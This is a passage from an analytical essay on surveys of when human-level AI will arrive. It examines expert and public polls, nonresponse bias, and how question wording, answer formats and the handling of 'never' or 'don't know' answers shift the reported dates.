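| HLMI and full automation merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can support a headline date of 2047 or 2073. Merging alone should have made all three dates later, but the 80% date moved seven years earlier, which can only be due to the median.

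Neither the median nor the mean is clearly the better way to combine researchers' forecasts. Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether one combines years or probabilities. The median is the natural choice for describing what the middle researcher believes. For prediction, the mean gives weight to a confident minority, who may know something others don't, but it also softens extreme views a great deal. On these data, Adamczewski found that the mean gave roughly the same result as the geometric mean of odds would if every probability were limited to between 10% and 90%.

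Adamczewski was far more confident about showing how much researchers disagree. In the fixed-probabilities format, 15% of respondents thought HLMI would reach a 50% chance of arriving within seven years, and another 15% thought this would take at least fifty years. In the other format, the most doubtful 15% gave HLMI a 4% chance or less of arriving within twenty years, while the most confident 15% gave it a 75% chance or more. Even for 2103, the middle half of the answers on the merged curve ranged from a 25% chance to a 100% chance.

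Grace and colleagues point out that the confidence band around the published 2023 curve is narrower than the 2022 band because more people answered, not because they agreed more. The researchers may not know how divided they are. When the team asked 671 of them how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said not much and only 10% said a lot.

Grace and colleagues also asked a less direct question: how long respondents had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with the 24 years to a 50% chance of HLMI. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but this is a very rough check. Reaching human level in one area, such as speech recognition, is a much narrower achievement than doing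 every task, and most respondents said that progress in their area had been speeding up.

### The people who do not answer

Most of the researchers whom AI Impacts invites never reply, and the combined date will mislead if non-respondents think differently from respondents. Whether some kinds of researcher are more likely to reply than others matters more than the overall response rate. Suppose a tenth of researchers expect HLMI very soon and are twice as likely as the rest to reply. They will make up 18% of the sample, whether the overall response rate is 4% or 40%. A very high response rate does limit the bias, because if 80% of everyone invited replies, that tenth can be at most 1.3 times as likely to reply as the rest.

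One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post on the 2023 results, thought that a 15% response rate did not seriously undermine the main conclusions. Another doubted that such a broad group could all be experts. Grace thinks people underrate the survey because they misunderstand how it works, and the *FAQ* says a terse write-up of the 2022 round may have contributed to the misunderstanding.

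Grace and colleagues reply in part that a 15% response rate is normal. In an earlier review of 199 surveys, the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair answer to the criticism that the team did a poor job, but it doesn't show that the people who replied are typical.

Their comparison of respondents with non-respondents is better evidence. The team looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

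These gaps affect the combined date only if the groups also predict different dates for HLMI. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the predicted date, but region did, with people who had studied in Asia giving dates 11 years earlier. They made up nearly two fifths of those who answered the HLMI question, so giving Asia its proper share would make the combined date less than a year earlier. This calculation is crude because it mixes where people live with where they studied, but the correction is clearly small.

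Researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential may also be more likely to take the survey, and Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may contain too many of them. But in 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them had given very early dates and none belonged in the sample, removing them would move the middle respondent by only about four percentile points. A 100% response rate, though, wouldn't correct for optimism about AI among people who chose it as a career.

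These checks don't resolve the main uncertainty, because nobody knows what the non-respondents think about HLMI. Two researchers with the same employer, country and citation count can give forecasts decades apart, and comparing such traits can't detect a bias unrelated to them. A constant bias would mostly cancel out in comparisons between survey rounds, but the response rate halved between 2016 and 2024, so it would be optimistic to assume that the bias stayed the same.

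Collecting more replies does not remove nonresponse bias either. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues received replies from more than 4,000 AI researchers for a survey published in 2025, but these were only about 4% of those invited. On a yes-or-no question, 4,000 replies have a sampling error of about ±1.5 percentage points, compared with ±2.5 for the 1,580 replies in AI Impacts' latest round. That extra point of precision matters little if the 96% who did not reply differ from those who did by five or ten points.

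The two surveys' results on existential risk are compatible, though they can seem to contradict each other. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, apparently this one, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. In AI Impacts' latest round, 51% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. A person can believe that such a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and still consider misinformation a more pressing worry.

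### Region and employer

The regional gap has appeared in each of the first three rounds. In 2016, respondents from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while North Americans gave the same chance within 74 years. By 2023, the gap between respondents who had studied in Asia and everyone else was down to 11 years. Both groups publish at the same conferences and are predicting the same event.

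Grace and colleagues report no comparable gap in HLMI dates between industry and academia. The two groups also had similar views on the long-run effects of HLMI, and both gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The shortage of industry researchers in the sample may therefore have had little effect on the results.

Industry is a broad category, however, and the sample probably underrepresents the few leading companies, whose employees are most likely to know about unreleased systems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more skeptical than the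 company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate a date, but they suggest that a survey with more people from these companies would produce an earlier one. The effect on the average might still be small. If people from these companies made up a tenth of the sample and gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2042, while everyone else gave it 50%, the average forecast for that year would rise only to 54%.

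## Experiments on how question wording changes the date

The AI Impacts surveys are also controlled experiments, because each researcher sees a randomly chosen version of a question. Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance. If hundreds of people who saw one version give much later dates than hundreds who saw another, the wording must be the cause. Such an experiment can't show which version comes closer to what people believe, let alone which date is right. It also can't show which part of the wording mattered if the versions differ in several ways.

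Averaging the forecasts doesn't remove the effect of wording, just as it doesn't remove other errors that forecasters share. Grace and colleagues count this effect as evidence against the accuracy of even the combined forecasts.

### Every task or every occupation

The largest gap is between the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. People do many tasks outside any occupation, so on a strict reading FAOL should come no later than HLMI. But in every round, the researchers surveyed put FAOL more than fifty years later.

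| Round | Year of 50% chance of HLMI | Year of 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio. Since 2022, the FAOL date has been roughly four times as far away as the HLMI date (93 years against 24 in 2023, and 74 against 18 in 2024), so subtracting a fixed number of years doesn't correct for the wording. The wording also affects the apparent trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

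The gap also appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski lists for 2023, so curve fitting did not create it. The median answer for the time until a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. The median answer for the chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Adamczewski also found that FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 formed a large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so the combined date of 2116 is partly a compromise between two groups of researchers.

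Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the gap exists. Perhaps people think of a task as something short and self-contained, such as drafting a contract, and of an occupation as including everything around it, such as noticing what needs doing and calming an angry client. If so, machines could do every "task" long before they could do a lawyer's job. The definitions don't specify how big a task can be, so this reading is possible, but the only evidence for it is the gap it is meant to explain.

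The questions asked before FAOL are a more concrete possible explanation for the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates. The FAOL group first forecast when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last, and gave a date for that too, before reaching FAOL. The HLMI group was not asked about specific occupations first. Someone who has just said 15 years for salespeople, 40 for surgeons and 90 for midwives can hardly answer 25 for all occupations.

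If this lead-in caused the later date, that date isn't necessarily the worse estimate. The list may have made people consider hard cases that the HLMI group overlooked, or it may just have led them to space out their answers. Measuring the lead-in's effect would require asking some people about FAOL without it and others about HLMI after a similar list of tasks.

Some respondents may also have estimated when occupations would be automated instead of when they could be. The word "occupation" brings to mind employers, licenses and unions, which could delay automation long after it became feasible. Sarma and colleagues misread FAOL this way, and researchers hurrying through a questionnaire could easily have done the same. But one misreading doesn't show how common the mistake is, and to explain the whole gap, employers would have to take another 69 years to adopt machines that were already better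 and cheaper than people.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL group could allow for wars or bans. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The HLMI curve reaches about 80% by the 2110s. To lower that to the FAOL group's 50%, respondents would have to assign a nearly 40% chance to a disruption that blocked full automation for the rest of the century.

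The economist Jakub Growiec suspects that some people give very late dates because they resist the idea of an AI takeover. Full automation would include management, politics and strategy, which conflicts with the common view of AI as a tool under human control. But a question about "every task" also covers those decisions, so his suggestion explains the gap only if the FAOL question makes people think about them more.

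The lead-in seems the most likely main cause, because it is the biggest difference between what the two groups saw. But this is a guess, since the survey changed the definition, the lead-in and the assumption about disruption at the same time.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

The comparison between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats is cleaner, because both groups read the same definition of HLMI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the group given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, while the group given fixed years put it at 2057. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year drop in the combined date between 2022 and 2023.

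The published date of 2047 therefore depends on AI Impacts' decision to give each format to half the sample. If everyone had received fixed probabilities, the published date would have been about 2040. Müller and Bostrom used only that format, which probably made their dates earlier than a survey using both formats would have found.

Each researcher saw only one format, so no respondent has two curves to compare. Suppose a researcher called Clara answered both formats in October 2023 and gave the median answer to every question. The figures marked "about" come from the gamma curve that fits her fixed-probabilities answers.

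| HLMI arrives by | Clara's chance, fixed probabilities | Clara's chance, fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | about 24% | 10% |
| 2043 | 50% | 30% |
| 2063 | about 80% | 50% |

Going by her first curve, Clara should accept an even bet that HLMI will arrive by 2043, but going by her second, she should want odds of more than two to one for the same bet. Her 50% date is also twenty years later on the second curve, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

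The effect also appears with nearer, more concrete milestones, such as when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. In Adamczewski's analysis, the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance that this would be possible by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% in 2043 or earlier.

One possible reason is that respondents in the fixed-probabilities format give the year when the chance reaches 90%, which suggests that it will reach 90%. Someone who doubts this has to write "never" or make up a distant year. In the fixed-years format, the same person can enter a low percentage for every period. This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiment measured the effect but did not test its cause.

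The drop between 2022 and 2023 remains after allowing for these effects. Even the longer of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, and the FAOL date also moved much closer. Comparisons over time are more reliable than the dates themselves, provided the wording and the mix of formats stay the same.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest wording effect in this field concerns the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that it had asked college graduates for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median was 5%, or 1 in 20, when people answered in percentages. Other people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues cite a gap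 of nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the same research for existential risk from AI.

The answer format and the examples both changed here. The examples may have had a large effect, because anyone who considers extinction less likely than death by lightning then has to choose a number below 1 in 300,000. Without the examples, people tend to think in whole percentages, which leaves zero as the only answer for anything much rarer than 1%.

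In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace doubts that the effect undermines the researchers' own estimates of extinction risk. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would probably enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Grace knew of only one study that had found the effect, and it isn't clear that the tiny numbers are more reliable. Researchers who had thought a lot about the consequences of smarter-than-human machines had presumably had more practice with small probabilities, but their risk estimates were similar to other researchers' or somewhat higher.

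AI researchers were much more consistent when AI Impacts varied the question but still asked for percentages. In 2023, the median chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5% when the question asked about AI advances in general. It was 10% when the question asked only about humans failing to control AI, which is one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome. The narrower risk can't be more likely than the broader one, so the answers are inconsistent, but they differ by a factor of two, far less than the factor of 750,000.

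The effect is probably much weaker for AGI dates. A median date concerns a 50% chance, and most people understand "50%" and "1 in 2" as the same thing. The plausible range of answers is also much narrower. A 750,000-fold increase would turn a 20-year forecast into 15 million years, an answer hardly anyone would give.

The early part of a timeline is more sensitive to how the question is asked, because the probabilities there are small. In 2023, at least half of the researchers who gave a percentage for FAOL within ten years answered 0%. Some may have meant 1 in 200 and others 1 in a million. That difference could matter more than the median date to a government deciding whether to prepare for very early arrival.

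### When a share of votes becomes a probability

The people who write up a survey can also change its meaning. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its expert panel. It reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The remaining probability was split between "slow" progress, at 28%, and "moderate" progress, at 49%.

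But the question asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of the three scenarios as the best match for the general level of AI progress, not how likely each scenario was. Critics on an online forum objected that treating the answers as probabilities was like confusing a candidate's share of the vote with the chance of winning. A candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win.

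Suppose one panelist is sure that AI progress will be moderate, but also that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. This panelist answers 23% while giving the rapid scenario no chance. A second panelist sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. If this panelist reports the average share they expect, they also answer 23%.

In general, let $p$ be the chance that "rapid" really is the best match, $a$ the share of the panel that would choose it in that case, and $b$ the share that would choose it otherwise. The expected share $s$ is then

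$$s = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{s-b}{a-b}.$$

With $s$ = 23%, the chance of rapid progress depends heavily on how well the panel would agree.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it is the best match | Share choosing it if it is not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | about 19% |
| 60% | 20% | about 8% |
| 60% | 0% | about 38% |

The published 23% is the right probability if everyone on the panel recognizes rapid progress when it happens and nobody mistakenly sees it when it doesn't happen. Other combinations of $a$ and $b$ can also give 23%, but the survey had no question about either number.

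Even this calculation assumes that panelists reported an average. One critic asked how someone should answer if they saw a 51% chance of an unmistakable technological explosion and a 49% chance of almost no progress. The average share would be 51%, but the most likely share would be 100%. If panelists followed different rules, their combined answer has no single interpretation.

One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, as long as the text said "best matching". The author argued that asking people to predict the panel's judgment draws on the wisdom of the crowd and makes it possible to reward accurate answers. Both are good reasons to ask about the panel's judgment, but they don't make a predicted share a probability. By December 2, 2025, the institute had accepted the criticism and corrected its report and public summary. The corrected text says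 that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even "slow" progress included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less had no lower option, and the label "slow" made that progress sound unimpressive. The author replied that "best matching" covered slower worlds too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. But two panelists could then both choose "slow" while disagreeing about whether AI would improve at all.

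The institute's 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities because it asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

### Asking in several ways

AI Impacts found in its early survey rounds that wording affected the answers, and it has kept the different versions in every later round. It also tests the questions by having people think aloud as they answer, which can reveal misreadings before the survey begins. In the *FAQ*, Grace lists inconsistent answers across wordings among the survey's most serious limitations.

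A drawback of publishing several results is that readers pick one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both that and the much later FAOL date. This is Adamczewski's main reason for merging the two into a single forecast. Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so refusing to merge HLMI with FAOL would need further justification.

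A merged date is convenient, but it depends on the mix of questions and can make an unstable opinion look settled. Survey reports should give the separate results beside it. For 2023, these would include 2040 and 2057 for HLMI in the two formats, and 2116 for FAOL. Readers who see that range from one survey in one month will be less likely to read meaning into a five-year difference between two surveys with different questions.

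Surveys could also let respondents resolve their own inconsistencies. AI Impacts' respondents never saw the curves the analysts fitted to their answers. A questionnaire could show the curve immediately, along with what it implies in the other format, and let respondents change their answers. Clara would then see that she had given 2043 both a 50% and a 30% chance, and could decide which she believed. This would lengthen the survey and might reduce the response rate, so it may suit a small panel better than a mailing to 20,000 researchers.

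## Surveys of the general public

In polls of the general public, estimates of when human-level AI will arrive range from "within five years" to "never". Some of this variation may reflect real differences between countries and years, but most of it probably comes from differences in the questions, because few people have a date in mind before a pollster asks for one.

### Early dates from American polls

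In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was within 10, 20 and 50 years. *High-level machine intelligence*, their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When they combined the answers using AI Impacts' method, the forecast reached 50% in 2026. The forecast from AI researchers surveyed in 2016 reached 50% in 2061.

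But the public and the researchers read different definitions. Zhang and Dafoe's HLMI only has to beat the median human on almost all economically relevant tasks, a much lower bar than AI Impacts set. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the gap in forecasts. They thought the gap was too large, and they reported similarly early dates from a July 2017 pilot survey, which they said used the researchers' definition.

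Neither argument is convincing. It is quite possible that different wording moved the answers by 35 years, since the researchers' own dates for HLMI and full automation of labor were 75 years apart in 2016. The pilot's definition, as GovAI quotes it, describes systems that "can operate with the intelligence of an average human being", which is much easier to meet than the researchers' definition.

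The expert poll that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 is a fairer comparison because it also used an undemanding definition of advanced AI. Its median date was 2040, which reduces the gap from 35 years to 14, so the difference in definitions may explain more than half of the original gap. This estimate is rough because the two polls were more than five years apart and Müller and Bostrom used the fixed-probabilities format, which tends to produce earlier dates.

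The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes toward digital minds, got even earlier dates. For *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023 to guess how many years it would be until someone created the first AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. They deliberately left all three terms undefined. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) sum up the institute's surveys by writing that the public expects these systems within two to five years. Counted from mid-2023, that means 2025 to 2028.

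The 2023 medians exclude everyone who answered "never". The question is also worded as if the systems will certainly arrive, and respondents who have never heard of AGI can still enter a number such as "5".

### A Swedish survey in which most people said no

In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Umeå University sociologists Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza report a very different result. They invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to answer online or on paper, and 1,026 (25.4%) did so between June 24 and October 21, 2024.

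Respondents first said whether AI development would lead to computers or robots able to do every type of job as well as people. Only those who said yes went on to choose, from a list of periods, when this would happen. A question about superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control used the same two steps.

| Expected arrival | AI that does all jobs as well as people | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
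|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| 11–15 years | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| 16–20 years | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Will not happen | 71.6% | 66.1% |

Only 28.4% of respondents thought AI would ever do all jobs as well as people, so the median answer is "never". Of those who did, nearly half chose ten years or less, and the median falls in the 11–15 year range, or roughly 2035 to 2039. Only about a fifth of them chose more than 20 years, although according to the paper's abstract, respondents projected AGI beyond 20 years.

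Respondents chose between "will lead to" and "will not lead to", with no option for "maybe", and the analysts labelled the second answer "never". Someone who sees a 40% chance of AI doing all jobs would reasonably pick "will not", so if every Swede gave that estimate, the table would show 100% for "never".

This can't fully explain the difference between the Swedish survey and Zhang and Dafoe's. Three quarters of Zhang and Dafoe's American respondents gave HLMI at least a 70% chance of arriving by 2068, and people that confident would presumably have answered "will" to the Swedish question. The rest of the difference must come from the threshold, the country, the six years between the surveys or how the pollsters found respondents.

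The threshold probably matters. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that their question resembles the one on full automation of labor, for which AI researchers gave 2116 instead of 2047. The Swedish question is also stricter than the researchers' version in one respect. Respondents weren't told to ignore work where being human is an advantage, so anyone who thought of a priest, a midwife or a kindergarten teacher had a good reason to say no.

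### More people expect superintelligence than full automation

In the same survey, 33.9% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, more than the 28.4% who expected AI to do all jobs as well as people. So at least one respondent in twenty expected the first but not the second, and the true share could be much higher.

The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a program could outthink everyone and escape human control without being able to fix a roof or comfort a dying patient. But few respondents probably reasoned this way, because such a superintelligence could presumably also design better robots.

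A simpler explanation is that people took one question to be about human worth and the other to be about danger. Agreeing that a machine could do "all types of jobs as well as humans" means conceding that it could do one's own. People can say that machines will get out of control without conceding that, and their answer may just express unease about where AI is going. "Superintelligent" may also not have meant much more to some respondents than "very advanced".

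People who expected one bad outcome from AI tended to expect others, which gives some support to the view that they were answering from a general feeling about AI. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical method to sort respondents into three groups by their answers on five scenarios, leaving out the one about jobs. Among the optimists (47% of the sample), 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Among the ambivalent (42%), 65% did, and about 70% also expected mass unemployment and a serious deterioration of democracy. Some of this contrast is built in, because the superintelligence answers helped to define the groups.

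American polls from October 2025 show a similar tension. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults from September 29 to October 5 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It found that 67% thought companies or others would develop "superhuman AI", which the survey described as far exceeding the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. About three weeks later, YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo. Android Central reported that 61% of them thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence".

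If both samples represent the same population, at least 28% of Americans hold both views. Some may think a machine could beat people at everything without being intelligent. Others may have agreed with any statement the pollster presented. The YouGov statement also begins with a claim that few people would dispute, that AI will continue to improve.

### "Never", "already" and "don't know"

Design choices can push the same public toward early or late dates.

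| Survey | Threshold | How people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median human | A probability for each of three dates | 50% by 2026 |
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2023 | None given | A number of years; medians leave out "never" | Two to five years |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | All types of jobs, as well as humans | Will or will not, then a period | 71.6% "will not" |
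| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | As good as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks | A period, "already exists", "never" or "not sure" | Very few "never" |

The results depend heavily on how analysts treat answers of "never". If the Swedish team had dropped those answers, as the Sentience Institute did, they could have reported that the public expects AI to do every job within about 11 to 15 years. That would still be later than the American guesses, but it would no longer suggest that the public doubts this will happen.

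Offering "never" as an answer doesn't by itself lead many people to choose it. In Bryson Gillette's poll, very few people chose it, even for superhuman AI. The respondents had just read that several companies were working on the technology, and "never" was the seventh of eight options. In Sweden, respondents had to decide whether the development would happen at all before they saw any dates. That order probably leads more people to rule it out, though no poll has tested this directly.

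Some people think human-level AI already exists. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,052 American adults from March 8 to 19, 2023, and *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports that between a fifth and 28% of them held this view. Their standard for human-level intelligence may help explain it. Asked what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, 47% chose holding a conversation with one, which chatbots could do by then. Only 12% said an AI could never be as smart as a human.

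More people may now think that AI has already caught up with humans. In a YouGov poll of 1,110 American citizens in July 2026, 33% said AI was better than people at questions requiring complex reasoning, and 28% said it was worse. Those who consider AI better may think that a question about when it will match people is about something that has already happened.

The 2023 report by Dupont and colleagues also shows, apparently by accident, how much "don't know" answers can affect the results. The summary gives an average date for AGI between 2023 and 2029 and the share who thought AGI had already arrived as 28%, while the main text gives a median between 2030 and 2039 and a share of 21%.

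Both sets of figures could be right if they refer to different groups. The report also gives two figures for the share who saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction, 19% in the summary and 26% in the main text. According to the main text, the 26% figure counts only people who expressed an opinion. In both pairs, the lower figure is about three quarters of the higher one, which is what would happen if a quarter of respondents had answered "don't know" and only the higher figure excluded them. The following example uses the two published shares for "already exists" and invented figures for the rest.

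| Answer | Share of everyone | Share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Already exists | 21% | 28% |
| 2023–2029 | 18% | 24% |
| 2030–2039 | 17% | 23% |
| Later or never | 19% | 25% |
| Don't know | 25% | not counted |

The running total passes 50% in 2023–2029 among people with an opinion, but only in 2030–2039 among all respondents, because the second calculation treats "don't know" answers as if they came after every date. Including those answers would move the headline date by about a decade. Someone may instead have copied the later date from a companion poll by Public First, apparently of the UK, where the average answer was also 2030–2039.

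Many people say they don't know when a survey gives them that option. *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) reports an October 2023 poll of 1,021 Americans in which 17% to 30% answered "not sure" to each question about AI's effects by 2040. By contrast, the results for all three HLMI dates in Zhang and Dafoe's survey include all 2,000 respondents. Yet 18% of them chose "I don't know" when asked whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, so it seems likely that many were guessing about the dates.

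### Suggested dates and the choice of sample

People who are guessing take hints from a list of periods. Five of the six periods on the Swedish list fell within 20 years, so anyone who picked one near the middle chose a date in the 2030s. The most common answer was 6–10 years for five of the six scenarios, including medical breakthroughs, mass unemployment and AI that can do every job. People are unlikely to have worked out the same date for nearly all of these very different developments.

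Among respondents who gave dates for two scenarios, the dates were also positively correlated, with coefficients ranging from 0.37 to 0.70. For example, people who expected medical breakthroughs late also tended to expect the deterioration of democracy late. This may be because people have a general sense of how fast AI is moving, or just because they habitually choose from the top or the bottom of a list.

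The effect of sampling is harder to determine. The Swedish team drew names at random from the population and sent paper forms to people who had not answered online. Most American polls of this kind use online panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys. Weighting the answers to match the population corrects only for the traits that pollsters include.

Pauketat and colleagues tested how much the choice of online sample matters. In November and December 2024 they gave the same questionnaire to 1,099 Americans from Ipsos and other panels, and to 1,510 from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. The answers differed significantly on 82% of the items, even after weighting. In the first sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, compared with 11% in the Prolific sample. The Prolific group had much more experience with AI (64% had conversed with an AI, compared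 with 29% of the first sample), but differences in experience, age, income and politics explained little of the gap in attitudes.

So two online samples can disagree even when both closely match the census on age and sex. The Prolific group was more educated than the population and had lower incomes. A random sample could differ from both. To find out whether online panels give earlier dates than random samples, someone would have to ask both the same date question in the same month.

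### What predicts a person's answer

Education, gender and self-rated knowledge were poor predictors of the dates that respondents in Sweden gave. Fors Connolly and colleagues had expected men and more educated people to give earlier dates, but neither trait correlated significantly with the expected timing of any scenario. Older people expected uncontrollable superintelligence somewhat sooner (a correlation of −0.19), and people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly expected it somewhat later (0.14). None of the four traits correlated significantly with when people expected AI that can do all jobs.

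These correlations cover only people who thought the development would happen, fewer than 300 for the jobs question, so they don't show whether education or knowledge affects whether people answered "will" or "will not". Comparing the three groups of respondents partly answers this. People with higher education were more likely to be optimists than ambivalent or skeptical, and the optimists rarely expected uncontrollable superintelligence.

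In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 195 respondents had a degree in computer science or engineering. Their median probabilities that HLMI would arrive by 2028 and 2038 were 50% and 70%, almost the same as everyone else's. For 2068, their median was 73%, against 88% among people without such a degree. Technical training seems mainly to have made people less sure that HLMI would arrive within fifty years.

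Expectations about AI can relate differently to tested knowledge than to self-rated knowledge. Bryson Gillette quizzed people on which of 16 things AI could already do. It found that 86% of high scorers thought expert-level AI would be developed, compared with 59% of low scorers. But the figure was lower among people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert (71%) than among those who claimed only a basic understanding (76%). The quiz result is partly circular, because many of the correct answers were that AI could do the task, and people who think highly of current AI will naturally expect more from future systems. Expectations also differed by income, with 82% of people in households earning at least $100,000 expecting expert-level AI, compared with 67% in households earning less than $50,000.

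### Forecasts, or a record of what people expect

The best argument for treating the public's dates as forecasts is that the public doesn't share researchers' professional habits. Researchers may underrate progress because they spend their days on what doesn't work yet. Adding a second group with unrelated errors can make an average more accurate, even if that group is less accurate than the first. Averaging the public's 2026 with the researchers' 2061 would have given 2043 or 2044, close to researchers' own December 2024 estimate of 2042, so the public's answer now looks less naive than it must have in 2018.

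That match may well be luck, since the definitions differed and the researchers' latest date could itself be wrong. Nor does it show that the public knew anything. A median of 54% is close to what people would write if they had no idea and put down "fifty-fifty". (For the same reason, it proves little that 2026 is almost over and machines still can't do almost all economically relevant tasks, many of which are physical. Even odds allow for either outcome.)

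A better test is whether the answers respond to evidence. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, up from 42% a year earlier. People who are surprised by the speed of progress should expect human-level AI sooner. Yet the share expecting it by the end of the 2030s was 55%, compared with 56% the year before. Individuals may have changed their minds in both directions, but the public as a whole did not shift to earlier dates, which is a poor sign for a forecast.

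When the public and experts gave different answers to the same questions about AI capabilities, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The dates can be useful as a record of expectations even if they are inaccurate. Fors Connolly and colleagues argue that people's expectations affect which technologies they adopt, what they invest in and what they study. For example, a teenager who believes that AI will do every job by 2040 may choose a different degree. Expectations also affect what voters will accept. If experts warn of a danger within ten years but most voters think it will never arrive, a government that spends money preparing for it may look foolish. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) argue that the development of AI itself will depend partly on public opinion.

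This reading is more persuasive, but it assumes that people had expectations before they were surveyed. People probably don't base their careers or votes on a belief that changes from "never" to "within five years" depending on the questionnaire. The surveys are more believable on broad points, such as many Swedes' doubt that machines will ever fully replace human workers, than on any particular year.

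Dates may also matter less for policy than this argument suggests, because people who doubt that a technology will arrive can still want strict rules in case it does. In the Bryson Gillette survey, high and low scorers on the quiz differed by 27 percentage points on whether expert-level AI would be developed, but slow and heavily regulated development was among the three most popular approaches in both groups. The same was true among Democrats, Republicans, tech workers and people who had never used AI.

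## Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and AI-focused communities

People who forecast AGI on a website, or bet on it, have at least chosen to think about the question. They can also revise their answers at any time, which keeps the crowd's estimated date current, whereas a survey records opinion in a single month. Journalists and researchers quote the Metaculus date most often.

### How Metaculus combines its users' forecasts

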